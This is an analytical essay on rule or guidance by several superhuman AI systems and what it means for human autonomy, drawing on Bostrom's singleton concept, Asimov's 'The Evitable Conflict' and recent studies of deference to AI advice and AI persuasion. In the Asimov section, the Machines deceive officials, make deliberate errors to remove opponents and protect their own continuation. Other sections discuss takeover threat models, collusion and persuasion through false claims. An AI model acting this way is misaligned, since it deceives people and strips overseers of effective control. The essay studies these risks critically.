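# Rule or guidance by several superhuman AI systems, and what it would mean for human autonomy

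## What it means for several AI systems to direct human decisions

Software already ranks job applicants, steers drivers and suggests treatments, though in most of these uses a person still makes the final decision. For decades, philosophers, novelists and forecasters have considered a more extreme case, a world with more than one superhuman AI system. Such a system would outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. These systems might advise people, direct them or govern them. Some writers expect this to end in tyranny or extinction. Others think people would live better under such systems than they ever have under human government, and a few have proposed building a version of this world.

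Much of the dispute is over what would be left of human autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. That depends partly on how many independent powers the world contains, which is different from the number of AI systems, and partly on what happens when a person disagrees with an AI system's conclusion.

### One power or several

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

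Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers much more than a lone ruler. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It even allows for a singleton without a ruler, such as a moral code whose followers favor other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can catch cheats easily enough, everyone else does better by joining, until the code coordinates the whole world. Many different independent agents may go on pursuing their own ends inside a singleton, as citizens do in a liberal democracy.

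A multipolar world, by contrast, has several comparably powerful AI systems, or several owners of such systems, and none of them can overrule all the others. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short AI Alignment Forum glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, uses the term more loosely for any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include a world where AI never became powerful.

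Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that a multipolar world could give rise to a singleton almost immediately, through a treaty that resolves all the important problems of global coordination. Monitoring compliance and punishing violations are expensive among human states, but advanced AI might make both cheap. Some AI systems might also be able to precommit, which means binding themselves unbreakably to a course of action in a way the other side can verify. People and institutions can do this only occasionally, and never with full credibility.

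Precommitment makes promises believable, but it also allows extreme demands. Suppose a deal cannot go ahead without one particular AI system. If that system moves first and commits to refusing anything below 99% of the gains, the others can have 1% or nothing. They could protect themselves by committing to reject unfair offers, but they would have to do so first. If two systems have each committed to taking most of the gains, they will either reach no deal or go to war. Bostrom hoped, but did not claim to know, that the parties would settle on some norm of fairness, because a fair split is a Schelling point, the outcome each would expect the others to expect. He was firmer about timing. Hard bargaining might skew the terms, but he saw no clear reason why it would long delay an agreement if the parties were ever going to reach one.

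Ten AI systems under a treaty count as one power if they can enforce the treaty and no outsider can break it, because together they then have both of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. Suppose the ten have agreed on who may farm which land. A farmer who dislikes one system's ruling can go to the other nine, but each will give the same ruling. If any system could leave the treaty at will, the farmer might still find one that disagreed. We therefore learn rather little from the number of AI systems in a world until we know what they have agreed and whether they can hold each other to it.

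Bostrom also did not think that staying multipolar would make people safe. Each owner would still have to get their AI system to do what they want, which is hard even with one system, and coordination failures between the systems would add to the danger.

### Four degrees of authority

Each AI system can have more or less authority over a given decision, however many systems there are. The simplest way to sort these levels of authority is first by what happens if the person does nothing, and then by what happens if the person objects.

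| What the AI system does | If the person does nothing | In a hospital | Nearest of Bostrom's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Nothing happens | Lists the drugs that treat an infection | Oracle |
| Recommends, and a person decides | Nothing happens | Names the best drug; a doctor prescribes it or another | Oracle |
| Acts unless a person objects | The AI system's plan goes ahead | Orders the drug in ten minutes unless a doctor cancels | Genie or sovereign that announces its plans |
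| Decides, and no person can overturn it | The plan goes ahead, and an objection changes nothing | Gives the drug through a pump that staff cannot stop | Sovereign beyond human control |

An advisory AI gives answers or recommendations that a person may decline, so the decision remains the person's. A directive AI acts by default, or regardless of what people say, and its output is final unless someone manages to overturn it.

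The oracle, the genie and the sovereign come from the tenth chapter of Bostrom's book, which Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. These types match the four degrees only roughly, because Bostrom sorted machines by how they operate, while the degrees sort them by who prevails in a disagreement. Grace pointed out that an AI which did an office job and never took over anything would also be a sovereign, though its employer could presumably still dismiss it. A genie, by contrast, may be impossible to stop partway through a command.

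Bostrom suggested that a genie or a sovereign could have a preview function, describing what it will do before doing it. Such a preview would make a right to object valuable. Grace doubted how far it would help. The AI system can't describe the whole future in a conversation, so it has to choose what to mention. If it has misunderstood what people value and doesn't know where it went wrong, it also doesn't know which details to point out. A preview works only when the system is aware of some feature that might upset people but is unsure whether it would.

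Waiting for people also slows AI systems down. Grace thought that a system that checked in once a day might lose little, while one that needed a person to follow every internal choice could become very slow, perhaps too slow to compete with systems that don't wait. A singleton could accept the delay, but rivals in a multipolar world might not feel able to, and each would then have a reason to move from recommending to acting by default.

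### Signing without deciding

The table describes what the rules allow, which can differ considerably from what happens in practice. A person has formal control over a decision if the rules assign it to that person. Effective control is more demanding because it requires that the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted it to be.

An AI system that officially only advises can in practice make the decisions. A housing officer, for example, might receive a list every morning of 200 families that software has matched to flats. Under the rules, no match counts until she signs it, but she has only an hour for the whole list. She can't see why the software preferred one family to another, her manager wants a written reason for every change, and moving one family disrupts forty other matches. If she has signed every list for three years without changing a match, the software is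 in effect allocating the flats.

Her record alone doesn't prove this. A colleague with the same unbroken run of signatures might read every file, agree with the matches, and be able to strike out any he disagreed with. He would have effective control, which she lacks. To tell the two apart, one would have to know what happens when either of them wants a different result, and that hasn't happened in three years of approvals.

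### What people could lose

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to shape what happens, whether or not anyone harms them. It does not follow automatically from AI systems becoming powerful. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, shows that inferring that people must have less power because AI systems have more conflates two kinds of power.

Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Having power over people doesn't necessarily make them worse off. An honourable basketball coach has power over a team that consented to the training and benefits from it. Someone can also gain power to do things without anyone else losing out. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more as a result, but so can the patients. The usual argument for expecting AI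 systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. This argument concerns power to do things, so it needs further steps to show that anyone would be worse off.

Bales describes three kinds of loss. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is damage to people's capacity to build a good life, such as their access to food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy as they please. Humanity would have no say in most of what happens, even though nobody would be short of anything.

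According to Bales, how likely such losses are depends on claims that nobody has yet established. One is that some AI systems will have goals so broad in space and time that no amount of resources is enough. Another is that AI systems will go through a stage when they are strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to gain from human labour or fear human resistance. A third is that they will gain more from force than from trade. The number of systems matters to this third claim because, if there are several powerful AI systems, people might ally with some against others, which would make trying to seize power riskier. Bales acknowledges that he doesn't model how multiple AI systems would interact, and he notes that many systems with modest goals might together do as much damage as one with vast goals.

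He also assumes, for the sake of argument, AI systems with no concern for human flourishing. The distinctions are just as useful for aligned systems, which pursue what the people they serve want or would endorse. An aligned system could expand what everyone can do and still take over every important decision. It could also leave decisions with people while shaping what they believe and prefer. Bales mentions this last possibility only in a footnote, as closely related to disenfranchisement, but for systems that excel at persuasion it seems to me at least as pressing as force. If the housing officer's software could persuade her never to want a different list, she might have effective control in the strict sense, since the list would have been different if she had wanted it to be, but she would hardly be using her own judgement.

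### Five levers

People who live under AI guidance or rule may still be able to refuse a decision, compare AI systems and switch between them, understand why a system decided as it did, remove it from its role, or leave. They can have some of these powers without the others. Football players can't overturn a referee's decision, for example, but the league can decline to hire the referee again. Likewise, people might be unable to overrule an AI system's decisions but easily able to vote it out later.

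Comparing AI systems and switching between them is the means of control that requires several systems, and those systems must be independent. It fails if they collude, that is, cooperate against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. A patient who consults ten colluding systems is worse off than with one, because the matching opinions give a false reason for confidence. Understanding changes nothing on its own, but people who lack it will refuse good advice and accept bad advice without knowing which they have done.

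Part of Bostrom's case against singletons in 2005 was that people in a bad one have nowhere else to go. When one state goes bad, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and those who stay can see from their neighbours that something better is possible. None of this can happen in a bad singleton, because it has no rivals or neighbours.

### Aristotle's types of rule

*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) applies Aristotle's classification of governments to rule by AI. Aristotle sorted governments by the number of rulers (one, few or many) and by whether they rule for the common good or their own.

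Inoue treats a singleton as rule by one, which would be a philosopher king or monarch if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. A multipolar world is rule by a few. Inoue expects it to be an oligarchy, since competition pushes each ruler towards its own interest. The good version would be an aristocracy held together by something like a much stronger nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Inoue considers possible but highly improbable. Rule by many corresponds to an "ecosystem" scenario from Japanese alignment researchers, in which AI systems, people and companies all depend on one another. It becomes a polity, Aristotle's name for good rule by the many, if the network coordinates well, and mob rule if it doesn't. Inoue favours this scenario, arguing that AI systems would want to preserve a network they rely on.

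That last step looks weak, because AI systems might rely heavily on one another and hardly at all on people. Their interest in preserving the network would then give them little reason to protect the people in it. Bales argues that sufficiently capable systems would have little to gain from human labour.

The classification has other gaps. The few rulers in the multipolar case are states or companies that hold the AI, so AI systems that rule in their own right barely appear. Its "one" is also narrower than Bostrom's singleton, which could be a democracy with billions of voters. Most importantly, Aristotle's two questions don't cover the difference between advice and command, or what a person can do about a bad decision. Inoue's scheme would classify two AI aristocracies that serve the common good the same way, even if people could refuse the decisions of one and remove it from power but could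 do neither with the other.

### Why "several" is a live premise

No AI developer has kept a long lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the leader changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

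The figure of 17 appears to count models, so it rises even when a company overtakes its own earlier model. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. The numbers may change slightly, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a new statistical method for the index, dated 4 November 2026.

The models behind the frontier are close to it as well. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI also found that every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and by as much as 14. None of this guarantees a multipolar world later. Bostrom thought that a developer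 with a decisive lead could use it to stop the others from catching up, and a gap of four or seven months might be decisive if AI systems improve fast enough.

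## Asimov's four Machines: advice that cannot be defied

Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" describes a world economy that runs on the advice of four AI systems. The systems can't force anyone to follow their advice, but by the end one character has concluded that people can't disobey them. The story is mostly conversation, and it works well as an argument about how advice can become as binding as an order.

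By 2052, Asimov's Earth has a single government and 3.3 billion people in four Regions. Each Region has a human Vice-Co-ordinator and a Machine that works out what the factories, farms and mines should do. A World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, oversees them all from New York. War and famine are over. Formally, the Machines only give answers, though Deseret News (2026) describes them as in charge of the global robot economy. Byerley explains that people follow the answers because they know it is the wisest course.

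The Machines are robots, so they obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The Machines are narrower than a fully superhuman AI system. Byerley denies that they are "superbrains", but they have passed beyond detailed human control in collecting and analysing economic data.

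### Small errors

World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are falling short on production, and a food plant at Tientsin is laying off workers. None of this does much damage. Byerley worries anyway because the Machines supposedly can't make errors, and the wars may come back if people lose faith in them.

Byerley first tries to have the Machines inspected. The research director of the company that makes them replies that no human could inspect them. Mathematicians spent years designing one artificial brain, then used it to design a more complicated one, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. Byerley then gives a Machine the original steel data, its own answer and what actually happened, and asks it to explain the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

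Next he tours the Regions, where every official has an innocent explanation. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai, who calls his own job largely a sinecure, says waste is still below a tenth of one percent of output, although that is up to a hundred times the figure in the Machine's first years. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, blames the canal's delay on Francisco Villafranca, an engineer whose calculations led to a cave-in. Hiram Mackenzie, in the North, rules out false data. He says that if someone told a Machine that July in Iowa averages 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would give no answer, because the figure conflicts with all its other data.

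Byerley concludes that somebody is ignoring the Machines' correct answers. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who hate taking instructions from Machines. Its members include Villafranca, five directors of World Steel, and Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant in the East. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they are not members.

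Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him it won't work. She has noticed that the members have all done badly. Villafranca has lost his position. Vrasayana's plant failed after a more efficient competitor opened in the same city, and his Machine never warned him to renovate. The company that mines mercury at Almaden, which had at least one member among its leading men, is selling out. Calvin thinks the Machines made the errors on purpose, to move their opponents out of positions of influence. Because the Machines work for everyone, the First Law now requires them not to let *humanity* come to harm. Losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they protect themselves.

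Susan Calvin's revision of the First Law also weakens the Second, which requires robots to obey human orders. A robot that must not harm any individual can still obey most people most of the time, but a Machine that must protect humanity as a whole can disregard anyone's order, including a request for an explanation, whenever it judges that humanity would be worse off, and nobody can check that judgement.

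### Correcting for disobedience in advance

Calvin also explains why the Society couldn't have caused the errors by disobeying. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's directions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in which direction he tends to depart, and biases its next answer just enough that his disobedience produces the intended result.

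Suppose a Machine's target is 100 units and it predicts that a director will cut every order by 10%. It orders about 111, and he makes 100. (If he cuts by a fraction *d*, the Machine divides its target by 1 − *d*.) If he were willing to obey, the Machine would predict that too and order 100. He makes 100 either way, so he has no effective control over the output. Unlike the housing officer, who could strike out a match if she accepted the trouble it would cause, the director can refuse as often as he likes without penalty but can't change the result.

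The director loses his influence because the Machine can predict his reaction and also sets the number he reacts to. Prediction alone wouldn't be enough. A waiter who knows that a regular customer will order the soup hasn't taken the choice away from her.

The method therefore works only on people whose actions depend on what the Machine tells them. If the director makes 80 units whatever the order is, no order will make him produce 100. The Machine has to get the other 20 from another plant or have somebody else run his. Calvin doesn't separate these cases, but the distinction helps to explain why the Machines remove some executives, since they can correct for one who departs slightly from his orders but not for one who wants to be rid of the Machines.

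The director could regain some influence by becoming harder to predict. Suppose he obeys half the time and cuts by 20% the other half, and the Machine can't tell which is coming. If it keeps ordering 111, he makes 111 in some months and 89 in others, which still averages 100. If he decides by tossing a coin, he causes trouble without getting anything he wants. But if he cuts production in the months when he can see that his workers are exhausted, and the Machine has no data on that, output falls when he thinks it should.

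In the story, Mackenzie describes cotton buyers with this kind of judgement, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle. They can't explain how they do it, and no chemist knows quite what they are testing, so there is no data to give the Machine. Mackenzie offers this as proof that the Machine is only a tool. It seems better evidence of where people still make a difference, though perhaps not for long, because with enough past grades a Machine might learn to predict the buyers' grades without understanding how they reach them.

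Knowing the Machine's aim would help the director more. If he wants output 10% below the Machine's target, he has been cutting from a padded order. Once he knows that the target is 100, he can make 90. The Machine might still order ten more units elsewhere, but he would control his own plant, and he could tell other directors that their orders were padded too. The Machines withhold this kind of knowledge. Calvin points out that the Machine never said the steel error had no explanation. She thinks it refused to admit one because learning how far the Machines were steering them might make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

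A second adviser could tell the director what the first was doing, provided that it had a different aim. An AI system working for the steelworkers, for instance, would have a reason to tell him that 100 units were enough. A second adviser with the same aim as the first would confirm the order for 111. Much later, the engineer Eric Drexler based a proposal on advisers with rival aims.

### Four Machines with one aim

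Byerley's world already has four Machines to advise it, but he puts the steel question to only one. If Calvin is right, asking the other three wouldn't have helped, because the explanation would do the same harm whichever Machine gave it.

Calvin explains that a fault in one Machine would spread to the rest because each assumes, as part of its data, that the other three are working perfectly. The Machines never meet, bargain or sign a treaty in the story, but a deliberate bias could spread in the same way. An official who compared the four Machines' answers and found that they fitted together would learn little, because each Machine had relied on the others in reaching its own.

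More importantly, each Machine handles a Region, but none of them acts as its Region's advocate. Madame Szegeczowska, the European Vice-Co-ordinator, thinks, on her Machine's advice, that Europe is best off as an economic appendage of the North, and she doesn't much mind. A Machine that served only Europe might have looked for an alternative, and she would then have had two opinions to compare.

In Bostrom's terms, the four Machines together look like a singleton, because they control the world's economy and can deal with threats to their position. Of his examples of singletons, they most resemble the moral code that coordinates a world without a ruler, although the Machines don't need to catch cheats because none of them has a reason to cheat. People also can't escape the Machines by moving. The Tropic Region gains more people from immigration than from births, but all of these immigrants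 come under another Machine with the same aim.

Human officials provide no check on the Machines. Byerley holds the highest office on Earth, yet Calvin predicts that the Machines would thwart any attempt he made to ban the Society. She also suspects that he is a robot, though nobody will ever be able to prove it.

Calvin admits that her whole account is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Ching's explanation, that errors grow as the economy becomes more complicated, also fits some of the facts, without treating a Machine's silence as evidence. The best support for Calvin comes from Villafranca, who insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Ngoma assumed that Villafranca was covering up his own mistake, as he would expect a member of the Society to do. If Calvin is right, the Machines have discredited the people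 with first-hand evidence of the steering.

### Was humanity ever in control?

Byerley protests that the Society must be right, and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because people were always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces they didn't understand. The Machines do understand these forces, and she thinks the result may be wonderful.

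This argument has some merit. A slump can wreck a person's plans as thoroughly as any Machine, and he may have no job afterwards. Vrasayana became an engineer at the plant that replaced his, with less pay and responsibility but no real hardship. The Machines also treat their opponents more gently than Byerley would have. And if people had little control to begin with, they have lost less than Byerley feels they have, and they have gained peace and enough to eat.

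But the Machines, unlike blind forces, adjust their behaviour to defeat people who try to escape them. People who understand a blind force can often do something about it. Ngoma, for example, boasts that his Region has wiped out the tsetse fly and watered the deserts. Understanding the Machines doesn't help people in the same way, because the Machines use any plan to get around them as more data. Byerley's short history also counts against Calvin. He says the wars over colonies ended when the colonised peoples decided they could do without the colonisers, which sounds like people having a say.

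Markets are harder to distinguish from the Machines, because a market can also cancel out what one person does. Bernard de Mandeville argued in 1714 that a market left to find its own equilibrium would benefit the whole community, however greedy its members were, and SF Encyclopedia notes that Adam Smith later took up the idea. If one steel director in a competitive market cuts his output by 10%, his rivals fill the gap, so he has about as little control over total output as he would under a Machine.

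Unlike a market, the Machines could pursue a goal against everyone's wishes. If buyers come to want less steel, a market will produce less, even though nobody planned it. The Machines would produce less only if they judged that this was good for humanity. Calvin speculates that they may be leading people towards a pastoral society, complete urbanisation, a rigid caste system or anarchy, preferably without telling them, since people would fight the change.

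Philosophers often use "domination" to mean being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. The First Law restrains the Machines, but they decide what it requires, and no person can hold them to a different reading. Their kindness therefore doesn't settle whether they dominate people. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels later explored the same problem in a society whose people are much happier.

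### How readers have taken the story

At the end of the story, Byerley exclaims "How horrible!" and Calvin says "Perhaps how wonderful!" Some readers have sided with Byerley and others with Calvin. In a University of Georgia thesis, Googe (2017) argues that Asimov continued to believe through the Second World War that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict, which would put Asimov on Calvin's side. A review on the website Asimov Reviews also describes the story as a "golden picture" of a world under the Three Laws, but calls it weak because little happens in it.

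Philosophical Asides' blog post *I, Robot* (2012) takes the darker view that the robots seize the Earth through its economy and make mankind redundant. That seems right about government but wrong about work, since people in Asimov's 2052 can lose their say over the future and still be busy and useful. The Tropics are short of labour, Mackenzie says that capable men are still at a premium, and the workers from Vrasayana's plant easily found new jobs.

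*Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds* (Barnouw, 1979) ranks the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem among the most sophisticated commentators on the difficulties of complex societies in a technological age. In *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), his study of science fiction and forecasting, Lem complained that the genre's plots about the future were only superficially inventive. He mocked another Asimov story, in which Russians replace visiting American scientists with android copies that are also atomic bombs. But he praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable both for forecasting and empirically. The story's correction for disobedience, at least, requires only an adviser that records how people respond to its advice and can adjust what it tells them next.

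## Experiments on how readily people follow AI advice

Asimov's Machines padded their orders because some executives disobeyed them. Recent experiments suggest that an AI adviser would seldom need to. Most people who got advice from a chatbot took it, often even when it was wrong, and even though the chatbot had no authority over them. The AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than the Machines, and the decisions mattered less than how much steel to produce. But Asimov's account is fiction, while the experiments measure how far advice can direct people who are free to ignore it.

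### Advice about people's own lives

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

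In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, because the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies too. The trial therefore compares two kinds of advice. It had no group without a chatbot, and someone who took up walking may have been planning to anyway. The results also rely on self-reports, and some participants may have wanted to give a pleasing answer.

People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about small ones. Luettgau and colleagues used an AI system to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no reliable link between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. The researchers worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the risks. They may be right, but following the advice wasn't obviously a mistake,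 since people with serious problems have more reason to act and a filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them.

The advice didn't leave people measurably better off. Participants who discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, and the difference was gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

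When the chatbot had personal details about the participant, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the chatbot had only some demographic information and survey answers, much less than a system would have after talking with someone for years.

### Adopting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled whether the chatbot was right, so they could show what people do with bad advice, which the trial of personal advice couldn't. Their participants solved seven puzzles of a type in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten.

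Participants with access to GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation each time (summarized in Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

The first experiment involved 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The rest had one and opened it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

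The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Comparing how often people were right with and without a chatbot is more informative.

| Share of puzzles people got right | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
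| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. People opened the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the other puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the ones where they opened it. So roughly a third of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have got the puzzle right without it, and the rest would probably have made the same mistake anyway.

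The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. Shaw and Nave conclude that reward and feedback reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

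The table supports a less encouraging reading, with no sign that wrong answers did less damage once people had a reason to be careful. People given reward and feedback were also much better at solving puzzles alone, and a wrong chatbot still lowered their scores by 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. Chance could explain that difference, since each person solved only one puzzle alone.

"Surrender" may also be too strong a word in some cases. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but they couldn't see what people were thinking. A participant who read the explanation, tried to check it and was fooled would count the same as one who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

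### Handing over a judgement

Unlike puzzles, which have right answers, many personal decisions depend on what someone values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing such decisions to AI in ordinary life. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had Claude itself classify the conversations.

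The researchers searched for three patterns: the chatbot confirming a false belief, a user asking it to judge right and wrong, and a user having it make or script decisions that depend on the user's own values. Transcripts rarely show what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate cases were far more frequent in some areas of life. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

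Some users asked a chatbot what to write to a romantic partner, accepted its message word for word and came back for the next one. A few called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Users who asked for moral verdicts seldom disputed them.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were much lower when someone appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings given at the time are therefore a poor guide to whether people will later approve of having deferred to the chatbot. Developers use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used for this purpose and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how common disempowering answers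 were.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would otherwise have left the decision to a friend, a parent or a horoscope. It also analyses each conversation separately. Over 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of the human ones, but there were only four levels, and rating a "mild" case as "moderate" would still fall within that margin.

The patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. People might have been deferring more, or different people might have been leaving ratings.

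### Out-arguing experts

Unlike these chatbots, the several AI systems that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had the task of changing people's minds about politics. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

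In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. The figure was 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, after which they reached 9.7 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

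AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt lied to.

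The fourth experiment used real money. People talked with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of AI's effect on opinions wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people whom the researchers could survey again, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When donors got a second chance to give about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence on most people. An adviser that somebody consults every day could renew its influence, but the experiment didn't test this. Its participants were also paid to give a stranger their attention, for a median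 of 14 minutes in the first experiment, and few people would give a political campaign that kind of attention.

### Several agents that agree

A person with several AI advisers might feel outnumbered by them, or might play one off against another. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested the first possibility. In the experiment, 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents all took the participant's side on one issue and all opposed it on the other.

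The researchers kept the content of the discussion the same in every group, so people who heard from three agents didn't hear three times as many arguments. Even so, people with several agents moved further towards the agents' view when the agents opposed them, and became more extreme when the agents agreed with them. They also felt more pressure to side with the majority, and some wrote that they wanted to belong to the group of agents.

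Five agents didn't shift people's views further than three did. More people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and shifted the other way, perhaps because they began to feel ganged up on when all the agents agreed. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences could easily be noise.

People are often right to be impressed when advisers agree, but only if the advisers would make different mistakes. Suppose two AI advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If both are copies of one model, they always agree, and they are wrong 10% of the time.

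When several AI advisers agree, the person asking cannot tell whether they reached the same view independently or drew on the same source. Song and colleagues point out that anyone can easily set up many agents on the same source of data, so the number of agents that hold a view is no evidence of its accuracy. Buying advice from different companies would help, but models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

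### Advisers that disagree

Song and colleagues made their agents unanimous because consensus in human groups strengthens both the wish to fit in and the belief that the group knows something. By the same reasoning, one dissenting agent should weaken both, but their experiment didn't include one. They mention earlier research in which agents that provided different inputs overwhelmed or confused some users. Those users might go back to thinking for themselves or pick the adviser they like best.

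Other results suggest that disagreement between advisers could help people reject wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected more wrong answers when they had both a reward and feedback on their mistakes. A second adviser's disagreement is a weaker warning than feedback because it doesn't reveal which adviser is wrong, but it arrives before the person has committed to an answer. If the two advisers' errors are independent, as in the example above, the second would contradict 90% of the first one's mistakes.

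The person then has to choose between the advisers, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results are discouraging. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, they may side with whichever adviser makes more claims. If both advisers replied equally fast and at equal length, this advantage might cancel out, and the merits of the case would matter more. The researchers didn't test this, because they never had two AI systems argue opposite sides to one person.

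When both sides of a dispute rent their AI from the same few suppliers, those suppliers can influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This danger would remain even if the arguments were evenly matched. A person might hear two advisers debate and still never hear a view that both suppliers had excluded.

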